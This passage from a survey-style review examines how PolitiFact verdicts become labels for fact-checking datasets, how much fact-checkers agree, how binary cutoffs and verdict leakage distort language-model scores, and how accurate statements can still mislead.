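Many of these labels come from PolitiFact, an American organisation that began rating political statements in 2007. Its journalists choose a statement that they can check and that would make an ordinary reader wonder if it is true. They research it, publish an article setting out the evidence, and rate the statement on a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter.

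Turning this archive into a dataset is mostly clerical work. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, wrote a program to download every PolitiFact fact-check up to October 2024. For each one they stored the statement, speaker, dates, verdict and article text. They removed 298 items in which PolitiFact had judged whether a politician had changed position, and about 300 pages that their software could not process, leaving 24,611 claims. Nobody rechecks the claims at this stage, so PolitiFact's verdicts become the ground truth.

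The widely used LIAR dataset, which William Yang Wang published in 2017, contains about 12,800 short statements, each labelled with one of PolitiFact's six ratings. Other researchers extended it in 2018 with LIAR-PLUS, which adds the fact-checker's written justification for each verdict. *Beware of deception* (2023) introduces LIAR-PLUS-PLUS, which adds a shortened justification, and uses it to train a model that sorts claims into true, half-true and false. Thibault and colleagues tested GPT-4 on LIAR-New, a related dataset.

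LIAR also records how often PolitiFact gave each speaker a poor rating. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warns that this record can be unfair, because PolitiFact may check a politician's few controversial falsehoods and none of the many uncontroversial truths. A model given these counts can learn to associate particular people with falsehood, which may raise its score on LIAR without making it better at judging statements.

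### Two questions on one scale

PolitiFact defines its ratings briefly:

| Rating | Definition | Accurate? | Something missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with "nothing significant missing" | Yes | No |
| Mostly true | Accurate "but needs clarification or additional information" | Yes | Yes |
| Half true | "Partially accurate but leaves out important details" or context | Partly | Yes |
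| Mostly false | Has "an element of truth but ignores critical facts" | In some part | Yes |
| False | "Not accurate" | No | Not considered |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and "makes a ridiculous claim" | No | Not considered |

These definitions cover both whether a statement is accurate and whether it leaves out something important, so a lower rating does not always mean that more of the statement is wrong. The figure in the murder post (B) is correct, so "false" does not fit. "Mostly true" fits because the statement is accurate but needs the information that murders rose from two to three. "Mostly false" also fits because that information is a critical fact that would give readers a different impression. Fact-checkers who agree on the facts could therefore rate the post on either side of "half true".

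A statement might be rated "half true" because it gets one thing right and another wrong, or because it gets its facts right but takes them out of context. The rating is therefore not a midpoint on a scale of falsehood. It does not record which problem the fact-checker found, so training a model on it puts both kinds of statement in one class.

The two lowest ratings on the scale, "false" and "pants on fire", differ in how ridiculous the claim is. The forged-ballots post (A) could receive either, depending on how absurd the fact-checker finds it. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) therefore merged the two ratings before testing any models. Other researchers keep all six ratings and turn them into numbers. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026), for example, numbers them from 0 to 5 in order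 of credibility. Averaging these numbers treats the step from "pants on fire" to "false" as equal to the step from "mostly false" to "half true", though the first step is a matter of tone rather than substance.

### How far fact-checkers agree

If PolitiFact's verdicts are to serve as ground truth, it matters whether another competent fact-checker would have reached the same ones. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Both had checked only one statement in ten. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less often about ambiguous statements, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false". Lim suggests that politicians cause some of this disagreement by choosing ambiguous language.

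Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site that investigates rumours of all kinds. They collected 22,349 fact-checks from January 2016 to August 2022 and used software to find pairs of claims with similar wording, which matched 749 Snopes claims to claims at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 69.6%. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raised agreement only to 74.2%.

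They then read the 228 pairs with different ratings to find out why they differed:

- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire".
- In 59, the two had focused on different aspects of the claim. Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim "false" and PolitiFact "mostly false", because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.
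- In 57, the software had matched claims that were not really the same. One said that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the other that only one person died that day.
- In 13, Snopes had checked the claim earlier, when there was less evidence, and called it "unproven".
- In one, the verdicts truly conflicted. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship, and the organisations disagreed about whether "anyone" meant illegal immigrants or all Americans.

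Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree almost completely, which is reasonable as a judgement about journalism but too generous if the verdicts are to serve as training labels. The 57 mismatched pairs are not evidence about agreement, and leaving them out raises the share of identical ratings to about 75%. But the 59 differences of focus still count as disagreements between labels, even if the journalists had good reasons for them. The congressional pay claim, for example, would be labelled "false" in training data from Snopes and "mostly false" in data from PolitiFact.

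Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, took 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term as president that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse and searched for each in the *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading claims by Trump. They found 77.4% of the statements there. The share was about 80% for each of the three lowest ratings but only 65% for "half true".

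For the 109 statements whose severity ratings could be compared, the *Post*'s and PolitiFact's ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. The *Post* was almost always severe about statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but its ratings of "half true" statements looked close to random. It gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection four Pinocchios, its worst score. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land on which he had failed to build a golf course.

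The *Post*'s database contains only claims that the newspaper considered false or misleading, so the *Post* may have judged a missing statement true or never examined it. Markowitz and colleagues partly got around this problem by searching the database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found just one. The two organisations hardly ever contradicted each other on whether a statement was true or false.

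Published fact-checks cover claims that journalists chose. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) instead used articles that Facebook's software selected because they were widely shared, concerned politics or health, or seemed likely to be false. Three experienced freelance fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each, and labelled them "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". After a practice round of 20 articles, they worked without consulting one another.

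All three fact-checkers gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.38. The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy in more detail, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others. When Allen and colleagues discussed the practice articles with the fact-checkers, they found reasoned disagreements and no sign of careless work.

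### Why the studies seem to conflict

Much of the gap between one contradiction in 749 claims and a kappa of 0.38 comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| Study | What it compared | Exact rating | Broad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* | Weak in the middle of the scale | Fairly good at the extremes |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact, 749 matched claims | 69.6% the same | 74.2% the same; one real contradiction |
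| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* on Trump | Severity correlation of 0.45 | Almost no contradictions |
| Allen and colleagues | Three fact-checkers, 207 articles | All three agree on 49.3% | Not comparable |

Allen and colleagues' results look worse partly because three people have to agree. If all three match on 49.3% of articles and exactly one of the three possible pairs matches on 42.0%, an average pair matches on 49.3 + 42.0/3 ≈ 63%, which is not far below the 70% for Snopes and PolitiFact.

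Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of items. Claims that two organisations both chose to check tend to be famous and to have plenty of evidence available, whereas Facebook's software did not select for such claims. Published verdicts are also not always independent, and agreement between organisations that read each other's work is weaker evidence than agreement between people who could not confer. For example, PolitiFact cited Snopes's earlier "unproven" verdict in its own article on whether the rapper DMX had been vaccinated shortly before his heart attack.

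Lim's finding of a one-in-ten overlap means that the two organisations mostly chose different statements to check, and it does not show whether they would have agreed on the rest. The low overlap matters for a dataset because a developer who takes all the labels from one organisation has no second opinion on most of them.

Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as ground truth, as developers often do. The alternative is to hire several, as researchers did for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, where six professional fact-checkers rated each new article and their most common verdict became its label. Averaging scores seems to make them more consistent. Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers rate 207 articles and a separate group of four journalists rate the same articles. Pairs of journalists had an average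 correlation of 0.67 between their scores, while the journalists' average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average score.

### From six ratings to two

Many detectors have to give a yes-or-no answer, so their developers divide the scale in two. The dividing point determines how much of the dataset counts as "false". The table shows the effect on the 6,137 claims in DeVerna and colleagues' main test sample and on the larger collection of Sahitaj and colleagues. The middle column gives the F1 of a program that labels all 6,137 claims "false".

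| Ratings counted as "false" | DeVerna and colleagues | F1 for always answering "false" | Sahitaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire, false | 45% | 0.62 | 29% |
| The same, plus mostly false | 60% | 0.75 | 47% |
| The same, plus half true | 75% | 0.86 | 67% |

A program with no information about politics gains 0.24 in F1 when its developer moves two fact-checker ratings across the cutoff between true and false. Readers therefore need to know where the developer set the cutoff to judge whether an F1 of 0.85 for a "fake news detector" is good.

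The two collections also differ by up to 16 points at the same cut. Sahitaj and colleagues kept only claims by public figures, because PolitiFact had rated most of the anonymous social media posts false. The mix also changes over time. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* sought 200 claims for each rating from January 2021 to October 2024, but found only 165 that PolitiFact had rated "true". The proportion of falsehoods in such a dataset reflects what journalists thought worth checking and how the developer sampled their work, so it cannot be used to estimate how often politicians say false things.

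There is no standard way to divide fact-checkers' rating scales into two classes. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* splits the scale in the middle, which groups "half true" with "true", and Sahitaj and colleagues do the same. The developers in the Bristol project counted "half true" as misinformation, so one model would learn to accept "half true" statements and another would learn to flag them.

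Researchers sometimes group fact-checkers' ratings in whichever way a model classifies best. *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021) compares three ways of reducing six ratings to three and adopts the one on which a simple classifier did best. That scheme merges "pants on fire" with "false" and drops "mostly true" and "mostly false" claims from the data. Removing these intermediate claims makes the remaining categories easier to tell apart, but a deployed system would still encounter such claims.

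Merging rating categories generally raises agreement. It slightly raised agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports considerably stronger agreement between groups of lay judges and PolitiFact after six ratings were merged into three or two. But any remaining disagreement across a cutoff then becomes a direct contradiction.

Cutting a rating scale in half can make similar verdicts look like opposites, as happened in press coverage of a preliminary version of Lim's study. The coverage said that PolitiFact and the *Post* had given 14 of 70 statements "completely opposite" ratings, and headlines announced that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, found no claim that one organisation had rated entirely true and the other entirely false. The "opposites" appeared only because Lim had halved both scales. In four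 cases, for example, PolitiFact had said "mostly false" and the *Post* had given two Pinocchios, which are neighbouring ratings on different sides of the dividing line.

In DeVerna and colleagues' sample, 30% of the claims are rated "half true" or "mostly false". Lim found agreement weakest on these two ratings, and the usual cutoff between true and false falls between them. Two-way labels are therefore least reliable for these claims, and a model can't identify them from the labels alone.

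### Language models against the verdicts

Sahitaj and colleagues tested how the number of categories affects a model. They gave 17,856 PolitiFact claims to four open-weight Llama 3 models from 2024 and asked for a verdict on a five-, three- or two-way scale. In half of the tests, the models also received the top ten results of a web search. The researchers excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk", to keep other people's verdicts out of the evidence.

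The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (internal weights), did best:

| Categories | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Five | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

As the number of categories grew, the model's scores fell by more than the lower chance of a lucky guess would explain. With evidence, it closed 47% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the two-way task, 35% on the three-way task and 24% on the five-way task. It could often classify a claim as true or false, but not match PolitiFact's rating of how true or false the claim was.

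The agreement studies suggest that some of this is due to the rating scale. Measured against PolitiFact's ratings, Snopes's ratings would be about 70% accurate on the matched claims. A model that predicted the exact ratings with 95% accuracy would probably have learned PolitiFact's rating habits as well as the facts.

Much newer models still have trouble recognising true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to score how misleading posts are. The researchers tested this method on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, of which 1,958 were rated "false" or "mostly false". The model recognised 92% of these but only 52% of the "true" and "mostly true" claims. Overall it was right about 89% of the time, while labelling every claim "false" would have been right 91% of the time.

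The full-sized GPT-5.4 separated the ratings better. Its average misleadingness score was 0.37 for "true" claims, 0.55 for "mostly true", 0.77 for "mostly false" and 0.90 for "false". The fairly high score for "mostly true" may be correct, because PolitiFact uses that rating for accurate statements that need more information, and a reader without it may well be misled. The model was scoring how misleading a claim was, while the verdict also reflected its accuracy.

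Results also depend on how the researcher words the scale. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tests whether a model's labels stay the same when the prompt changes, using prompts that include several paraphrases of PolitiFact's definitions. In one, a "mostly false" statement ignores facts "that change the whole interpretation"; in another, it merely "ignores important facts". The murder post (B) fits the looser wording more easily. In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) tried seven versions of a five-way classification instruction on three small models. Slight changes in phrasing sometimes moved the F1 score by ten points.

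### Evidence that contains the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues reached far higher scores than Sahitaj and colleagues by giving the models different evidence. They tested 15 models on all six PolitiFact ratings. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and all were released by early 2025 and have since been superseded. They could also answer "not enough information", which never matches a PolitiFact verdict.

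In one condition, models saw only the claim and the name of the person who made it, and without web search their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.38. Models built to reason at length before answering did little better than the others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.26, and its accuracy was 27%, below the 31% it would have achieved by answering "false" every time.

In the other condition, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles. DeVerna and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3.5, to summarise 24,451 fact-checks. For each claim, a search program retrieved the most similar summaries. With six summaries, GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90. The average improvement across all models and settings was 233%.

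DeVerna and colleagues infer that these models can match evidence to the right rating but lack access to good information. The experiment cannot establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries included the one for the claim being tested. A model could therefore score about 0.9 by finding that summary and copying the verdict, without weighing any evidence. This would help when a politician repeats a claim that somebody has already checked, but not when the claim is new.

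Web search can also expose a model to the verdict. GPT-4o with search, but without the summaries, scored 0.76, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. Sahitaj and colleagues' filtered search results added only about five points to their best model's accuracy on five ratings. The models and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from the verdicts.

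Shukla and colleagues measured the effect by removing the verdicts. They chose about 3,000 PolitiFact claims, spread evenly over five ratings, and used the text of the articles as evidence. Three annotators then spent 20 to 25 minutes on each article, deleting everything that gave away the fact-checker's conclusion. One claim was that a photograph showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators deleted the remark that people were "mischaracterizing" an old picture, but kept the information that a photographer had taken it in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. A reader can still work out that the claim is false without being told.

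The deletions removed 18% of the text on average. They removed 25% from articles on false claims and 10% from articles on true ones, so even the amount of commentary was a clue to the rating. Three small models from 2024, given the claim and the evidence, then scored as follows in macro-F1:

| Model | Original articles | Verdict cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.20 |
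| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 0.3 (7 billion) | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Random guessing among five equally common ratings would score about 0.20, so the two models that did best on the original articles were close to chance once the cues were removed. The ranking of the three models also reversed, so a developer who chose the top scorer on the original articles would have picked the model that was best at spotting the fact-checker's opinion and worst at judging the claim without it.

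The cleaned articles still contained enough information to rate the claims. On a sample of 200 claims, Fleiss' kappa between the three annotators' ratings and PolitiFact's was 0.71. Larger models' scores also fell less. Shukla and colleagues set up a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to break each claim into smaller questions and answer them one at a time, and its score fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

Even this version is easier than checking a claim on the day somebody makes it. The remaining facts come from an article whose writer had already reached a verdict and chosen the facts that supported it, while a live system would have to find them among everything else published on the subject.

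## True statements that mislead

Even with all the evidence, a fact-checker must decide how to rate a claim that is accurate but misleading. PolitiFact gives such claims the middle ratings on its scale, which it also gives to partly false statements. Several recent datasets label misleading but accurate claims separately, based on what the audience is likely to conclude.

### What speakers say and what they imply

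The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished saying from implying in lectures in 1967. In one of his examples, a motorist who has run out of petrol meets a passer-by, who says there is a garage round the corner. The motorist concludes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because the remark would otherwise be no help, but the passer-by has said only that it exists. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. Listeners reach it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which means keeping to the point and telling them as much as they need. A passer-by who knows that the garage shut years ago can exploit this assumption to mislead the motorist with a true sentence.

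Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but it's shut." Labellers can use this as a rough test by adding the missing fact to a post. If the longer version contradicts itself, the post stated something false. If it makes sense but loses its point, the post only implied something that the fact undermines. For example, "Murders rose 50 per cent under this mayor, from two to three" makes sense but is much weaker as a criticism of the mayor.

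Content is misleading if it is likely to leave its audience with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, uses a slightly different standard, under which a message misleads to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one that the evidence and context warrant. A message that encourages an unsupported but true conclusion is misleading by Yi's standard but not by the first.

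### How accurate material misleads

The simplest way to mislead with a true statement is to leave out context. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, give the example of a politician who claims to have reduced the national debt by 15%, after it had grown by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, still larger than before the increase.

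A speaker can also mislead by choosing a convenient measure, starting date or unit. Yi describes a post that compared changes under Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the Supplemental Poverty Measure, an American statistic that counts government benefits as income. Its numbers were correct, but they encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it. The post gave too little attention to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of measure. In another of Yi's cases, the governor of West Virginia blamed "Bidenomics" when credit card debt first passed $1 trillion. Dollar totals tend to set records as prices and population grow, so a record is weak evidence about any president.

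Real images and quotations can mislead when someone puts them in a new context. For example, people posted an unaltered photograph of a car crash in Fort Worth as a crash in Eminence, Indiana. A caption that names the wrong town is a false statement, which a fact-checker can refute. But if a user posts the same picture with the words "Look what is happening to our towns", the caption contains no false statement, and a detector that reads only text has no evidence that the post misleads.

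Headlines can give a different impression from their articles, and many people see only the headline. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that more than 75% of links on social media are shared without a click. One of the paper's examples is a photograph with the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". A reader might suppose that the soldiers were keeping order, but according to the article they were there as part of a failed coup in which more than 265 people died.

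Yi's dataset gives some idea of how often fact-checkers meet each method. It contains 2,216 items from 2019 to 2025, most of which PolitiFact or FactCheck.org had examined. Politicians and candidates were the source of 44% of them, and 14% concerned health. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the evidence from each fact-check and proposed labels, and people then checked them. Yi assigned a main method to 2,052 items:

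| Main method | Share |
|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted quantity | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Attribution to the wrong source | 7.5% |

Under Yi's definitions, a statement can mislead through an unsupported inference or an omission without being false. Together, these two methods make up 42% of the items. The share of true but misleading statements is unknown because Yi did not record whether each statement was literally accurate. The dataset also cannot show how common any of these methods is in ordinary political talk, because fact-checkers chose the items and Yi judged only 63 of the 2,216 not misleading.

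An older count shows a similar pattern in advertising. Adair (2012), in *Half-truths fill the air*, reported that "half true" made up 32% of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements but 22% of its national ratings overall. "False" and "pants on fire" together made up 18% of the advertising ratings and 29% of the national ratings. Campaigns may prefer stretching a fact to making a false claim when they expect someone to check it.

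Researchers who study health and science also describe true statements that mislead, but they don't give figures for how common these are. Jevin West, quoted on the Pulitzer Center's website, says there are plenty of examples of things that are true but "completely misleading". An article in Scientific American argues that researchers who study only obviously false claims miss most of the problem. To measure what share of all posts are true but misleading, researchers would have to label a random sample, including posts nobody has complained about, and they would need a rule for deciding which omissions matter.

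### The murder post in full

The murder post (B) is an example of the cases such a rule must address. Its claim that murders rose by 50% is literally true, because they went from two to three.

The labeller has to decide which claim the statement implies. Readers might conclude only that more people were murdered, which is correct, or also that the town has become much more dangerous or that the mayor is to blame.

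The missing fact is that the numbers are tiny, which makes chance a likely explanation. Suppose murders in this town happen independently of one another, at an average of two a year that never changes. The probability of three or more in a given year is then

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.32

Even if the town were as safe as before, it would have three or more murders in about one year in three. The missing fact therefore undermines the conclusions about danger and blame, but not the conclusion that more people were murdered. A labeller who thinks readers will draw only that last conclusion should not label the post misleading.

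The labeller must also assume something about what readers already know. People elsewhere in the country may imagine dozens of victims when they read the percentage, but it would fool hardly anyone in the town, where everybody remembers the three who died. Even after choosing an audience, the labeller usually has to guess how many of its members the post would mislead and decide whether that is enough to call the post misleading.

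Suppose, finally, that the town has 5,000 residents. Three murders in a year is then a rate of 60 per 100,000, roughly ten times the recent US rate. A reader who concludes from the post that the town is dangerous is right, though a rise from two murders to three was a poor reason to think so. The post does not mislead this reader by either standard, because the conclusion is true and the murder rate supports it. The standards would differ if the mayor's policies had made the town more dangerous but nobody had evidence of it. A reader who blamed the mayor would then be right, but the post would still be misleading by Yi's standard, because the evidence did not warrant that conclusion.

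Two labellers could agree on every fact about the town and still choose different labels because they have different readers in mind. *Misinformed about misinformation* recommends that researchers be open about the assumptions behind defining content as misleading and a population as misled. For a labelled dataset, this would mean storing the implied claim, the missing fact and the assumed audience with each label, so that users could see what the labellers disagreed about.

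### Whether all communication misleads

A sceptic can object that no such procedure is objective, because the label "misleading" reflects the labeller's politics. Every statement leaves out most facts, so an omission is not a fault in itself. Someone has to decide which missing facts matter, and people with different politics will decide differently. The mayor's supporters will say that the post leaves out important numbers, while the mayor's opponents will say that a third death matters regardless of those numbers.

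Some evidence supports the sceptic's starting point. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which introduces a detector for missing information, sorts omissions in news into eight types. It reports that real news was more likely than misinformation to leave out the complexity of an issue. Misinformation was more likely to include who was responsible or how severe the danger was, since blame and alarm are much of its appeal. A program that only counted omissions would therefore flag a good deal of honest journalism. The sceptic's worry about politics is also realistic. The Scientific American article warns that studying misleading but not necessarily false content exposes researchers to charges of bias, and mentions the effective closure of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that conservatives had accused of censorship.

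The best reply is that many omissions change what readers believe, and researchers can test this. They could randomly assign people to see either the murder post or the same post with the missing fact added, then ask everyone roughly how many people had been murdered. If those who saw the original post gave much higher numbers, the omission had produced a false belief, whatever the researchers thought of the mayor. Choosing the question still requires judgement, but the mayor's supporters and opponents could choose it together before seeing any answers. Asking only about conclusions that the post invites also avoids the problem with Simion's formula, under which a true remark about rain could count as disinformation about somebody's walk.

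This reply works only if the implied conclusion is itself a checkable claim, meaning one that evidence could show to be true or false. "The debt is lower than when the term began" is checkable, and in the debt example it is false. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, offer a harder case, in which a politician claims that unemployment has reached its lowest level in half a century, "demonstrating that our economic policies are working". The politician leaves out three facts:

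- Most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work.
- Many discouraged workers had stopped looking and no longer counted as unemployed.
- Hospitality and retail had grown especially fast.

Tang, Wang and Tung treat the part-time jobs and the discouraged workers as critical and the growth in hospitality and retail as harmless. But whether the policies are "working" depends partly on what a person wants from an economy. A voter who cares more about the number of jobs than about their security could learn all three facts and still agree with the politician. Experiments on readers can't show that this voter is mistaken, so the sceptic is right about conclusions that depend on values like these.

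Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, argues that attention to misinformation distracts from more important ways information can mislead, and that it overlooks a competition to supply social groups with justifications for the stories they already favour. If this is right, some of the most influential political material will be the hardest kind to test, because a justification usually supports a value judgement as well as a factual claim.

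### A benchmark of news previews

Li and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by fixing the evidence in advance. They studied news previews (the headline and picture shown in a feed) and treated the full article as the standard. A preview is misleading if reading the article would substantially change a reader's view of what happened, who or what caused it, or how serious it was. If the article only adds detail, the preview is not misleading.

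They began with VisualNews, an existing collection of news pictures and articles, and chose stories on ten topics such as elections, crime and international relations. They dropped simple announcements and kept stories that raised questions such as why something had happened. A language model then labelled each item in three steps:

1. It saw only the preview, and wrote down what a reader would take the event to be and what it implied.
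2. It read the whole article and wrote down what an informed reader would understand.
3. It compared the two accounts and decided whether the difference was large enough to call the preview misleading.

Li and colleagues ran this procedure with GPT-4.1 and again with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept only the items that both models labeled the same way, just over 84% of the total. The final benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, and the test set is 1,000 of these. As with MALINT, leaving out the disputed items makes the test easier than real use.

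Three people then reviewed the test set and accepted the models' labels 94% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. That kappa is far above the 0.38 that Allen and colleagues found among professional fact-checkers, but the tasks were very different. Li and colleagues' reviewers saw the model's two accounts and its verdict, and said whether they agreed. People who are shown a reasoned answer first tend to accept it, so the 94% probably overstates how often the reviewers would have reached the same label on their own.

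The reviewers' disagreements show the audience problem again. In the Taksim Square case, some reviewers called the headline misleading because they thought it suggested routine guard duty, but one immediately connected the soldiers with the coup and did not find it misleading. Another preview pairs a picture with the headline "Democratic presidential candidate Bernie Sanders campaigns in Columbia SC on Monday", but the article is about anger at Wall Street in both parties. That headline reads like a photo caption, and VisualNews came out of research on captions. People may expect less of a caption than of a headline. If so, some of these previews are incomplete but not misleading.

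Li and colleagues gave the test previews and their articles to open-weight models from 2025 and earlier, which newer ones have since overtaken. The table shows the share of each kind of preview that some of them recognised:

| Model | Not misleading | Misleading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| The same, reasoning version | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
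| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| The same, reasoning version | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| OMGuard | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The small Qwen model missed most of the misleading previews. Its reasoning version caught many more but wrongly flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to exaggerate small differences between preview and article. They trained the small model on the benchmark's other 5,000 items to make their own system, OMGuard, which writes out what the preview suggests and what the article supports before it decides. OMGuard matched the accuracy of a model nearly thirty times its size, although some of this gain may come from learning to imitate the two models that made the labels.

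Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rewrite the 500 misleading test headlines, adding at most three words to each. Under the same labelling procedure, 78% of the new versions were no longer labelled misleading. This supports the reply to the sceptic, because lack of space was not a good excuse for most of these omissions. However, a language model judged the results, and the experiment would be stronger if readers had done so.

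### Half-truths in a fact-checking archive

Most political claims have no single article to serve as the standard. Tang, Wang and Tung used PolitiFact's archive and defined a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits "critical hidden evidence", information that would make the claim's implied conclusion much less plausible. Their dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, has 14,994 claims in three classes. They put claims rated "mostly true" or "half true" in the half-true class and claims with lower ratings in the false class.

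The class is only a rough substitute for the definition, because some "half true" statements are partly inaccurate. *Beware of deception* quotes a television advertisement, rated "half true" by PolitiFact, in which the Florida Democratic Party said that Governor Rick Scott had cut education "to pay for" corporate tax breaks. The doubtful part was the link between the cuts and the tax breaks, which the advertisement stated outright. Conversely, a fact-checker who rated the murder post "mostly false" would put it in the class of false claims, even though its figure is correct.

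Tang, Wang and Tung built a program called TRACER, which re-examines a verdict in stages. It first sorts the evidence into facts the claim presents and facts it omits. It then writes down the conclusion that the claim invites and lists assumptions that must hold for that conclusion to follow. For each assumption, it checks whether the conclusion would still follow if the assumption were false. If not, the program searches the omitted facts for any that bear on that assumption. For the murder post, the invited conclusion might be that the mayor has made the town more dangerous, and one assumption would be that the rise in murders is too large to be chance. The conclusion fails without this assumption, so the count of two and three murders is critical, while the mayor's age is not.

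The test set has 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 1,501 are false, 406 half-true and 93 true. A program that always answered "false" would be 75% accurate, and one that always answered "half-true" would have an F1 of 0.34 on that class. Tang, Zhang and colleagues later ran several systems on these claims using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with these results:

| System | Evidence | F1 on half-truths |
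|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | From the fact-check | 0.53 |
| The same, with TRACER | From the fact-check | 0.60 |
| RADAR | From the fact-check | 0.61 |
| FIRE, which alternates searching and checking | From a search | 0.34 |
| RADAR | From a search | 0.57 |

Their own system, RADAR, uses three copies of the model. One, the "Politician", makes the best case for the claim from the evidence. Another, the "Scientist", looks for what is missing. The third judges the exchange and can stop it early. RADAR did little better than TRACER when both had the facts from PolitiFact's article, where a journalist had already found what the claim left out. When the systems had to search a collection of about 42,000 documents, FIRE scored no better than the program that always answers "half-true", while RADAR's score fell by only about five points.

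On another dataset, AVeriTeC, RADAR's F1 on the nearest equivalent class was only 0.24. That class combines cherry-picked claims with claims on which the evidence conflicts, so it is unclear from the score whether RADAR failed to find omissions or the labels marked something other than omission.

Other work suggests that giving a model more background helps. Albertson et al. (*Beyond Binary*, 2025) raised accuracy on claims of mixed truth by 15 points by supplying a nuanced account of the event with each claim. When they removed the nuance, the model's decisions moved towards the extremes. A detector described in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes the missing fact as a sentence before judging an article, whereas earlier programs recorded only the type of omission.

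### Scores and false alarms

Newer models are good at working out what a message implies. Yi gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each claim with a short note on its speaker, date and setting but none of the evidence. When the models wrote down what a reader would probably conclude, between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference in meaning. They were much worse at naming the method used to mislead. Claude Fable 5 had the best macro-F1 on that task, at 0.52.

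The models were worst at recognising messages that were not misleading. Four of them had F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on this class, and Claude Fable 5 reached 0.39. The dataset has only 63 such messages, so a few wrong flags are enough to lower the score sharply. But the pattern is also consistent with models treating any disputed claim as suspect, which would give a platform that used them many false alarms.

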